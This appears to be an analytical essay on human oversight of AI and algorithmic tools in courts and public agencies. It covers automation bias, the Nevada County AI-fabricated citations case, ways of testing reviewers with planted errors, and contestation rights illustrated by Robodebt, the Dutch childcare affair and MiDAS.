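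Stevenson and Doleac, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, studied sentencing in Virginia. They found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from a risk tool's advice. For Black defendants, the departures went towards longer sentences. Letting judges override a tool can therefore bring in their own biases as well as useful knowledge.

Unaided judges also make systematic mistakes. In another study in the review, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. The researchers estimated that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates come from simulations that assume someone follows the algorithm. Even so, they show that the PSA's poor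 performance against one judge doesn't apply to algorithms in general.

### Warnings and timing

*Loomis* requires written warnings with risk scores, and Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in real past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at recognising who would reoffend.

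The researchers also tried plainer language and told participants how inaccurate the predictions were, with much the same result. People followed the advice less only after the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers. But they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth. A warning can evidently make people more suspicious without helping them see which advice is wrong.

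The timing of the advice may matter more. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge a series of defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its answer before making their own judgment and others saw it afterwards. The system's wrong answers reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw them before judging.

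An office could use this by asking reviewers to record their own conclusion before they open the software's. That would also let the office measure over-reliance. But the reviewer would have to do the whole job first, which would remove much of the time saving.

The participants in these experiments weren't judges, and not all laboratory results show heavy reliance on machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one experiment in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with such advice made better predictions than people without it but did worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by following it more.

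### Is frequent overriding reassuring?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. The Dane County trial supports their conclusion, because the recommendation had very little effect on the judge's decisions. The evidence from Virginia also supports it, because the tool's influence on sentences fell over time.

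The number of overrides doesn't show whether a judge is overriding the incorrect recommendations. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 700 are correct. Two judges each follow 700 recommendations and override 300, and every override reverses the outcome. The first judge overrides 240 incorrect recommendations and 60 correct ones, which results in 880 correct decisions. The second overrides at random, rejecting 90 incorrect recommendations and 210 correct ones, which results in 580 correct decisions, fewer than the 700 that would have come from accepting every recommendation.

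The 62-judge study suggests that real judges differ in this way. The Dane County results also fit the objection, because the judge overrode many recommendations, yet seeing them led to no measurable improvement. Automation bias may have been small there, but a low rate of deference doesn't guarantee an accurate review.

The quality of the advice also matters. Researchers often measure a risk tool by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend above one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, with scores from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge may often disagree with such a tool because they have noticed how often it is wrong, and might defer more to software that is usually right.

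A drafted judgment also differs from a score in ways that could make it harder to reject. A judge who disagrees with the PSA only has to choose the other kind of bond, whereas rejecting a draft means writing a new one, often with a full list of cases still waiting. Unlike a score, a draft also gives reasons specific to the defendant. Trials of risk scores can't show how strong these effects are.

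The closest field evidence on drafts comes from Pakistan, but it is incomplete. Judges there asked JudgeGPT for substantive help tens of thousands of times, but the researchers didn't test whether the judges noticed its errors. The default judgment trial did measure this, and the students over-relied on the assistant in only a few cases per requirement. However, the students had a citation to the file for each finding and did not have a backlog of cases.

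Software can also influence a judge through another person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that still holds in some courts, a program's advice could have far more influence when a prosecutor adopts it than when the judge sees it as a program's score. A judge might override the PSA in a quarter of cases and still accept nearly every recommendation another program drafted for the prosecutor.

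## What must the reviewing lawyer do, and how can the review be tested?

A prosecutor who passes a program's recommendation to a judge is professionally responsible for it, however little of it she wrote. American lawyers' duties come mainly from state rules of conduct, which most states base on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the model rules to generative AI. It doesn't bind courts, but it serves as a national baseline.

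### Duties that come with a signature

According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), competence under Opinion 512 includes a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and lawyers may draw on an expert for it. They must also check the tool's output, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if their own earlier tests give them good reason to rely on the tool.

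A lawyer who supervises others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that they follow the rules. If she tells junior colleagues to draft with AI, she should also tell them what to check, and she should review some of their work.

The duty of candour forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct one they have made. A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it may not have known it was false, but courts can still punish her for failing to check, and she has to correct the filing once she finds out.

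Independent judgment means that the lawyer reaches her own view. She can agree with the software, but she should be able to defend her conclusion without mentioning the software.

These duties vary between lawyers. A private lawyer represents one side, so if software finds a fact that hurts her client, she usually needn't volunteer it unless disclosure rules require her to. But she must tell the court about controlling law against her client that the other side has missed.

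A prosecutor can't be so partisan, because she needs probable cause for a charge and must disclose exculpatory evidence. The guidelines for prosecutors across the Americas in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) would have AI tools look as hard for evidence of innocence as for evidence of guilt, and would bar software from replacing the prosecutor's decision to charge. The guidelines have no legal force, but they are stricter than many offices' practice. They class even a program that summarises a file for the prosecutor as high risk, because she may build her theory of the case on the summary.

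A judge has no client and makes the decision. Williams reports that New York's court committee on AI advises that a judge may delegate drafting to software but not judgment. The two are hard to separate in practice, because judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong only when they try to write the reasons for it. A judge who receives finished reasons loses that check. Arizona's Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The court has asked a committee to recommend standards and report its progress by March 2027.

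### Careful review without error rates

New York's court rule on AI, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It allows people to use AI in court filings and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must "carefully review" it and make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. The filer certifies the review by signing the document, and a court can impose sanctions if the review was inadequate. People without lawyers face the same expectations.

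Williams, who works for the New York courts, examined this rule and nine other sources of guidance for the state's lawyers and judges, including ethics opinions, court policies, bar association reports and training materials. They repeatedly call for careful checking, but none gives error rates that would help a reviewer decide where to concentrate. To decide that, the reviewer would need to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious its failures are, and how likely a reader is to notice them.

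Studies mostly cover the first of these. Williams cites one in which general chatbots answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. Both tested older products. Even with current figures of this kind, a court attorney wouldn't know how often a program misreads the date of last payment in a scanned debt file.

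Institutions have filled the gap with procedures. New York's courts train all their staff and approve particular tools, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. In a report, a bar association tells legal aid groups to track their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise for it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed invented material anyway, and the court ordered training.

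Williams's claim that no body of evidence exists outside the search for relevant documents in litigation is slightly too strong. The Los Angeles default judgment trial measured how often one assistant was right on each of seven requirements, and how many defects its users caught. These are two of the three things a reviewer needs, though the trial covered only one task. It required independent audits of court files, so few offices will run such a trial alone.

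Missing error rates don't excuse a lawyer who cites an invented case, because she can look up every citation in a brief whether the tool invents one in ten or one in a thousand. She needs error rates more for mistakes that take a long time to find, such as a relevant page the software missed.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of invented citations, which contained more than 2,293 incidents worldwide when Williams consulted it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) gives his count for California as more than 130. The counts cover only filings in which somebody noticed the problem. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI in the same period, so the counts can't be turned into an error rate.

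### The Nevada County briefs

Prosecutors in Nevada County, in northern California, filed at least six briefs with fabricated authorities in four criminal cases in 2025. Much of the detail comes from Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*. They represent one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller, so this is one side's account, but the prosecutors' office has conceded the main point.

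On 13 August 2025, prosecutor Madison Maxwell filed a brief opposing a defendant's request for mental health treatment instead of prosecution. It cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, only one of which was both real and accurately cited throughout. Two weeks later, in another case, a judge raised invented quotations by one of Maxwell's colleagues with Lydia Stuart, the second-in-command of their office. Stuart says the office immediately warned its lawyers and told them to check their old filings.

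A week after that hearing, Maxwell asked the Court of Appeal to keep Kjoller in jail. Her brief cited three cases that don't exist. One of the citations led to a real but unrelated decision about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Anyone who looked up the citations in a legal database would have noticed the errors within minutes.

At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026) reports that the office at first defended the brief, telling the court that "the errored citations belong to real cases". Maxwell's explanations included having too many browser tabs open. The ABA Journal reports that Kjoller got a new bail hearing, but that the Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court told the lower court to make the office explain why it should not face sanctions, and allowed that court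 to appoint a referee to take evidence.

In February, the office admitted sanctionable misconduct and said the citations bore "all the markings" of AI errors. It argued that the court needn't go further because the office had taken the prosecutor off her cases and found only minor problems in a review of 18 months of briefs. Santina and colleagues object that the office has not explained how it did the review. The office had also called the errors in the Kjoller case minor before it conceded they looked like AI errors.

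Maxwell resigned in May and now works for the district attorney in nearby Sutter County. In August, she said in a sworn statement that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and had refused to let her report the errors and apologise straight away. She said she hadn't known that language models can invent cases. She also blamed her workload and brain fog caused by diabetes, and couldn't say which errors came from the AI. Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, and nobody has yet tested her account in court.

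Days later, the Court of Appeal acted on the request for a referee. The Los Angeles Times reports that it appointed a judge, while Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* describes an "intention to appoint" one. CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* reports that the district attorney said he looks forward to working with the "court-appointed referee". The court had not yet ruled at the time of that report.

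California courts have moved faster against private lawyers than against prosecutors. One panel fined a Los Angeles-area lawyer $10,000 over more than 20 made-up quotations, and judges have since fined 19 other lawyers and people representing themselves. Inferring a double standard from one county would be unfair, but the delay is uncomfortable because the prosecutors used their brief to argue for keeping a man in jail.

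### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation that built or bought it.

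Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people generally can't do the checking that policies requiring human oversight expect of them. He says these policies therefore make faulty software look safe and shift responsibility away from the agency that chose it. Green would require an agency to show that its reviewers can do the job before it relies on them.

Maxwell fits Elish's description only in part. If Maxwell's statement is true, she was in her first job, using a tool that her managers had promoted and nobody had taught her to use, and she lost her cases when it went wrong. But she wrote and signed the briefs, and she could have looked up the citations. A better example would be a caseworker who has four minutes per file, a summary without page references, and a manager who must approve every disagreement with the software. If she confirms a wrong refusal, the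 agency can discipline her for missing something she had no realistic chance of seeing.

Review can work, despite Elish and Green's objections, when the reviewer has time, information and authority. The Los Angeles students had all three, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The authority to refuse a finding can even make up for missing information. The Arizona commissioner declined to find probable cause against a drink-driving suspect, and released him, because he didn't know how much of the trooper's report AI had written. The report was damning on its face, describing a car travelling at over 100 mph, signs of intoxication and open containers of alcohol. The release looks harsh on the police, and prosecutors later charged the man anyway, but the commissioner avoided making a finding he couldn't support, and the police now have a reason to attach the officer's original account.

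None of this refutes Green, because the students had no backlog and few caseworkers have a judge's independence. His demand for proof is reasonable, and an office can meet it only by testing its own reviewers under their normal workload.

### A review in six steps

The table shows a full review of the invented debt case, in which the complaint and an account statement give payment dates a year apart.

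| Step | In the debt case | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and the rule | The company must have sued within four years of a last payment that sworn evidence supports | Not tested separately; both groups in Los Angeles used a checklist |
| Form a provisional view | The reviewer checks the complaint and exhibits briefly before opening the software's finding | Some, from people who were not judges |
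| Open the cited passages | She reads the alleged date on page 2 | Good for speed, moderate for accuracy |
| Search for contrary and missing material | She searches the exhibits for other payment dates and finds page 31 | Weak and mixed |
| Decide | She refuses the judgment, because the company must prove the later payment and hasn't | Not tested separately |
| Record the reasons | She notes both dates, the pages she read and the page she couldn't | No test of whether it improves accuracy |

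Reading the rule first keeps the reviewer from merely proofreading. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, told ABC15 that an officer verifies each AI-drafted report and that a supervisor then approves it for content and accuracy. One such report still lacked the facts needed for a felony charge. Both reviewers could have confirmed every sentence in it without noticing that it omitted facts the law required.

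Forming a provisional view before looking at the software's answer takes time. In a debt file, the reviewer could limit that view to the two dates that decide the deadline, but for a serious criminal charge she should read much more.

Searching for material the tool missed is the hardest step, though a word search can find simple facts. Searching a 55-page file for "payment" takes a minute or two and would find the second date, provided the scan is legible. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. That is too pessimistic for simple facts but closer to the truth for a criminal file, where a message about a broken boiler can be an alibi and the reviewer wouldn't know to search for "boiler".

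Williams lists some honest choices for a reviewer who lacks time for all six steps. The reviewer can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts she can check, check everything however long it takes, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Someone else often bears that risk. If a court attorney skips the search, for example, the risk falls on a debtor who never came to court.

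The reviewer's reasons can be short. A note such as "Refused: complaint says 2021, statement on page 31 says 2020, no sworn evidence of a later payment, page 40 illegible" takes half a minute to write and, unlike a ticked box, lets a supervisor see what the reviewer did.

### What 30,000 reviews cost

The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year. Reviewing that many would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. If one person can spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, the 3,000-hour difference is nearly two full-time jobs.

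Four minutes is not much time to review a case. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a study of American food benefits, experienced caseworkers in one state took just under five minutes to check a case for income errors alone and about seven and a half minutes for broader checks.

To estimate how many defective files get through, an office needs four figures. All of those below are assumptions, although the first comes from the small Los Angeles audit:

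- 4% of the files have a serious defect, which makes 1,200.
- The software misses a fifth of the defects, or 240.
- The reviewer catches half of the defects that the software missed, so 120 pass.
- The reviewer acts correctly on every defect that the software flagged.

The last assumption is optimistic. If she wrongly dismisses 5% of the 960 correct flags, another 48 defective files pass and the total rises to 168. The first assumption matters more, because at a defect rate of 2% or 8%, neither of which the audit rules out, the original 120 would be 60 or 240.

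The least certain assumption is that the reviewer catches half of the defects the software missed. She may catch far fewer, because those defects tend to be subtle and the screen shows the file as fine. If she catches only a tenth, 216 defective files pass.

Suppose that with ten minutes instead of four, she would catch three-quarters of the missed defects rather than half. The court would stop 60 more wrong judgments a year for 3,000 hours of work, or 50 hours each. That may be worth the time, but only a test can show whether extra time has this effect.

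### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors. A supervisor takes files that have been carefully checked and found sound, introduces an error into the software's finding or its evidence trail, and mixes the files into the normal queue. Reviewers know that such tests happen but not when. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

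Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. To get the margin down to five points, the office would need about 250 planted errors. If it planted one error in every 100 files, even 50 errors would require 5,000 files. An office can test its reviewers as a group this way, but it would take very long to measure one person. Planting errors more often would be faster, but reviewers who expect a trap in every tenth file will read more carefully than usual.

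The kind of error used in a test matters as much as the number of errors. Williams describes a test in which researchers inserted mistakes into legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The systems reliably caught citations to cases that don't exist, but not wrong page references or misstated holdings. Human reviewers may miss similar errors. A useful test would therefore include a wrong date, an outdated rule, a quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, and an evidence trail from which the supervisor has removed the contrary passage.

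The test should also include files without errors, because a reviewer who rejected every file would catch all 50 planted errors. In the same study, the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

The supervisor must make sure no planted error affects a real person, either by using copies of closed files or by stopping the test files before a decision goes out. A prosecutor can't test a judge by filing a false statement, because prosecutors have a duty of candour to the court.

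Blind second review uses real errors instead of invented ones. Another lawyer decides the same file without seeing the software's finding or the first reviewer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. Comparing the two reviewers' independent lists of defective files also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 defective files in a batch and the second finds 24, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first reviewer's 30, or two-thirds. If she caught two-thirds of all the defective files, the batch contains 36. Together they found 34, so both missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, because a defect that is hard for one lawyer to see is usually hard for the other too.

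An office should also read a random sample of files that the software did not flag. In the example of 30,000 files, suppose that a fifth of the flags are false alarms. The software then flags 1,200 files, and the other 28,800 contain the 240 defects it missed, or one in 120. A sample of 300 would contain two or three of them on average. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* files contains no defects, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 1%, or 288 files.

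American food benefits already have a check like this. Chohlas-Wood describes how state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files, re-interview the recipients and collect new information. The interviews are expensive, but they can reveal a job the recipient never mentioned, which rereading the file would not.

### Reading a reversal rate

Many offices will use a simpler measure, such as how often reviewers overturn the software. A low rate alone doesn't show whether the software is accurate or the reviewers are missing its mistakes. Suppose two offices each correctly reverse 10 of 1,000 dispositions. In the first, the software made 10 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 100 and they missed 90. A New York bar report tells legal aid groups to track the share of output that reviewers accept unchanged. Williams similarly points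 out that a high share may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

The rate becomes useful in combination with test results. As before, let *a* be the share of dispositions that are right before review, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of right ones that they reject by mistake. The reversal rate *R* is then

*R* = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ar*

Planted errors give an estimate of *c*, and the sound files in the test give an estimate of *r*. The office can then solve for the accuracy of the software:

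*a* = (*c* − *R*) ÷ (*c* − *r*)

If reviewers overturn 3% of dispositions, catch 80% of planted errors and reject 1% of sound files, the software is right about 97.5% of the time. This estimate depends heavily on how often reviewers reject sound files. If they reject 2% instead of 1%, the estimated error rate falls from about 2.5% to 1.3%. An office therefore needs many more sound test files than planted errors. Both kinds of test file should be about as difficult as the office's real work.

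### When software chooses what people see

These calculations assume that a person reviews every file. With triage, software decides which files a person reviews and may settle the rest itself. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) describes a program that judges whether a contract clause is evidence that a company complies with a rule. It accepts clauses with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Atri set the two cut-offs so that the program would decide as many clauses as possible while getting at most 2% of those decisions wrong on a validation set. The program settled 96–98% of clauses by itself.

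Suppose the program handles 10,000 clauses and sends 300 to a person. At the 2% limit, the other 9,700 would contain up to 194 errors that no human sees, however good the reviewer is. These would include the program's most confident mistakes, since it refers a clause to a person only when the score is in the middle.

A single limit on errors is a poor safeguard when one answer is rare. Only about 0.6% of the clauses in Atri's data counted as evidence of compliance. A program that rejected every clause would be wrong 0.6% of the time, well within the limit, but would miss all the evidence of compliance. Atri's program did much better, and its best version found about 98% of the compliant clauses. But an office that used a similar limit for benefit claims or criminal charges should set separate limits for wrongful grants and wrongful refusals, or for wrongful charges and wrongful releases.

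Triage can also narrow what a person looks for within a file. Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI system that flags possible errors in food benefit cases before payment, and a statistical model that ranks cases by risk. Reviewers start with the flags and check only the flagged item. If the system flags a mistyped wage, they correct the wage and move on, even if the housing costs in the same case are also wrong. The system can't flag income from an undisclosed job, because nothing in the file points to it.

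Combining AI flags with risk scores could still be worthwhile. In the simulation, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much. However, Chohlas-Wood assumed three rates that nobody has measured in a working system: the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, 80% of its flags are correct, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors flagged to them.

Triage also distorts the reversal rate. If 80% of flags are correct, a careful reviewer of flagged cases will overturn about 80% of them. The same reviewer would overturn fewer than 1% of the unflagged cases in the debt example, even if she caught every defect. If an office compared its staff by reversal rate, the differences would mostly reflect which cases each person was assigned.

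## How can the person affected contest the decision?

An office can test its reviewers thoroughly and still miss an error that only the affected person would recognise. Take the claimant whose benefits agency counted €300 of monthly income she no longer receives. If nothing in her file shows that the job ended, even a careful reviewer will confirm the refusal. A letter from her old employer would prove that it did, but she has to get the letter to someone who will act on it.

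### Six steps, and how each can fail

The person affected first has to learn that the agency used software. If the refusal says only that her income is too high, she may assume that an official checked the figures and that she has misunderstood the limit. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the federal laws behind many American programs require notice and a chance to be heard. But notice of a refusal needn't mention the software.

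She then needs reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "we counted €300 a month from the bakery".

The third step is to see the evidence trail, because the €300 may have come from an old tax record or from somebody with a similar name. American credit reports often contain such mistakes. NACA (2026), an association of consumer advocates, told federal rule-makers that these mistakes are hard to remove because nobody wants to take responsibility for the software.

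Fourth, she may need help to write the objection and meet the deadline. If she has four weeks to object, a free adviser with a six-week waiting list cannot help her in time.

Fifth, her objection must reach someone independent of the first review. A second official who opens the same screen and sees the same €300 adds little independent judgment.

The last step is the remedy. The agency may pay her but leave the program unchanged, so it keeps counting income from jobs that other people have lost. Lawfare argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. This requires someone at the agency to ask why the program got her case wrong.

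Small losses at each step add up. If 80% of people with a wrong decision get through each of the first five steps, the share who have their own case corrected is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. The 80% is invented, and someone who fails at one step is probably more likely to struggle with the next. Still, an agency could do reasonably well at every step and leave most of its errors in place.

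### Robodebt, the Dutch childcare affair and MiDAS

Three government programs failed at different steps. Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued parents who received childcare benefits. Michigan used its MiDAS system to look for fraud in unemployment claims.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
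| What the software concluded | The person had under-reported income and owed money | The application carried a high risk of error or fraud | The claimant had committed fraud |
| Human check | Officials had largely stopped checking the calculation before sending out a debt | Officials examined high-risk files but did not see why the score was high | None for many of the fraud findings |
| What the person could see | A request to confirm an income figure, with little explanation of the method | A demand for repayment, often without a clear reason | A questionnaire, often in an online account they no longer used |
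| How the errors came to light | Recipients' complaints, tribunal rulings and lawsuits, then a royal commission | A lawyer for the parents, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament, then a parliamentary inquiry | Appeals, lawsuits and a state audit, then the agency's own re-examination |

Robodebt's central mistake was in its arithmetic. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. When someone didn't supply payslips to explain a mismatch, the program divided the annual figure evenly across the year. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, lose her job and then claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The program would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights and calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits.

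Some recipients got through the first five steps. Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency generally accepted the ruling in each case but kept using averaging. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other recipients couldn't rely on them, and for years a win helped only the person who brought the case. When one woman sued in the Federal Court, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. In 2019, the government conceded in a second woman's case that her debt had no proper legal basis. A royal commission later examined how the scheme had lasted so long.

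The Dutch affair is a less straightforward example of faulty software, because the tax authority did more than check the files chosen by a risk model that used nationality as a factor. It also pursued whole groups of parents through their childminding agencies, then demanded all the money back for small faults, such as a missing proof of payment. Parents who asked for their files could receive pages of blacked-out text. Many did reach an independent judge and still lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh, all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority.

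When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, Michigan's MiDAS system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and failing to reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. Many people had stopped claiming by then and had no reason to check their accounts. Some learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. In 2015, Michigan stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. When the agency re-examined the findings its software had made alone, it reversed the great majority.

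### Rights for individuals or checks on the system

An audit before launch could have found Robodebt's averaging error for everybody, but not that one claimant had left her job at the bakery. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) note that American proposals focus on checking whole systems, and argue for also giving individuals a right to contest decisions. They would model this right on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but adapt it to automated decisions.

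A right to contest a decision can be a broad standard or a detailed rule. The GDPR's right is a broad standard, since it gives little detail about who should hear the challenge or how quickly. Kaminski and Urban compare it with existing schemes, including the American law on credit card billing errors, which is much more detailed. A cardholder writes to the bank, which has to investigate by a deadline and can't collect the disputed sum in the meantime. American copyright law also has a detailed procedure. A website takes material down when a copyright owner complains, and generally puts it back if the person who posted it objects and the owner doesn't sue.

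A broad standard allows for unusual cases, but it lets the agency decide what counts as a proper hearing. Detailed rules are cheaper to apply thousands of times and easier to enforce, but they can favour people who fill in the forms correctly, whatever the merits of their case. For benefit debts, the detailed rule looks better, mainly because it pauses collection. With that pause, Australians could have looked for old payslips while the agency wasn't taking money from them.

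Neither design stops an agency from settling with the few people who complain. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, Robodebt recipients could have demanded a ruling on averaging itself, which the agency couldn't have avoided by cancelling one woman's debt.

### What the defence needs in a criminal case

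A person accused of a crime has stronger procedural rights than a benefit claimant, but needs more material to use them against a machine.

To contest the evidence, the defence first needs the source material. A memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the American federal courts, describes *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case in New York. The prosecution offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages that European police had intercepted. Three defence experts argued that the spreadsheets were not the original data, that somebody had probably used AI to create them, and that the files had changed several times before the defence received them. The prosecution had only a certificate that the files came from an electronic storage medium, and said it had no technical knowledge of how police had captured and decrypted the messages. The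 court refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of their accuracy.

The defence also needs to know which version of the system was used and what prompt it was given. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember his prompt. When the court ran the same prompt repeatedly in Copilot, it got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that the tool was reliable. If the police don't record the prompt and the version, a defence lawyer is unlikely to be able to reproduce the result.

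Error rates are hard to use in a challenge because a defendant can show that a machine is badly built and still lose if she can't show what it did in her case. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) describes a challenge to the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine. A software expert found 19,500 errors in its code and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. The court still allowed the reading, partly because he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that an error had caused a false result in that case, but it ordered changes to the program for future use.

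A low error rate also doesn't validate every number a program produces. DNA software that very rarely links the wrong person to a sample can still report a likelihood ratio that is ten times too high. This ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, and it has no true value to check against because it depends on modelling assumptions. Suppose one defensible set of assumptions gives 10,000 and another gives 1,000, and the odds before the DNA evidence are 1 to 1,000. The first ratio raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, while the second raises them to even, a probability of 50%. Only an expert is likely to know which assumptions to question.

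The expert needs access too. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society describes regularly seeing defendants denied information for cross-examination because it was a trade secret. The 2024 chapter proposes abolishing trade-secret privilege in criminal cases and having software tested independently before any trial. Trusted testers could examine the code in private, so the developer wouldn't have to publish it. This seems a fair compromise, although a general test can't replace the defence's own questions about the case.

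*The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) explains that when an accused person in Bulgaria disputes the transcript of a secretly recorded conversation, the court must obtain the original audio, let both sides listen to it and compare it with the transcript. If the two differ, the court appoints an expert. The accused doesn't have to pay for an expert before anyone listens to the recording. The same procedure would suit a police report that software drafted from body-camera audio, but it wouldn't help much with a risk score, which has no original recording to compare it with.

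### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to use sufficient facts and reliable methods. But a witness who isn't an expert may present a machine's conclusion without explaining it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it, which no rule squarely prevents.

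Proposed Rule 707 would apply the tests of Rule 702 to AI-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft after public comment. Under the new version, anyone offering AI output at trial without an expert witness would ordinarily still have to provide an expert beforehand to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation studies, would be enough. The other side would get reasonable notice. The accompanying note covers much of what the defence needs, directing judges to consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how the process works and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

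The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance it, and the revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project by 3 November.

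Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposed rule. NACA thinks that Rule 702 is enough for now and that a new rule could undermine the reliability it is meant to ensure. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already face AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin looks to the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program, though that could equally be a reason to exclude the program's statement.

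A strict rule would also burden defendants. In *United States v. Gafford*, a woman posted an Apple AirTag to herself and tracked it to the home of a man later convicted of stealing mail. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but a test parcel had arrived where it should, and the appeal court accepted that. The committee's memo treats the case as a warning about low standards. But a defendant might want to use similar location data to prove an alibi, and he might have to pay for an expert first if a court classed the data as AI.

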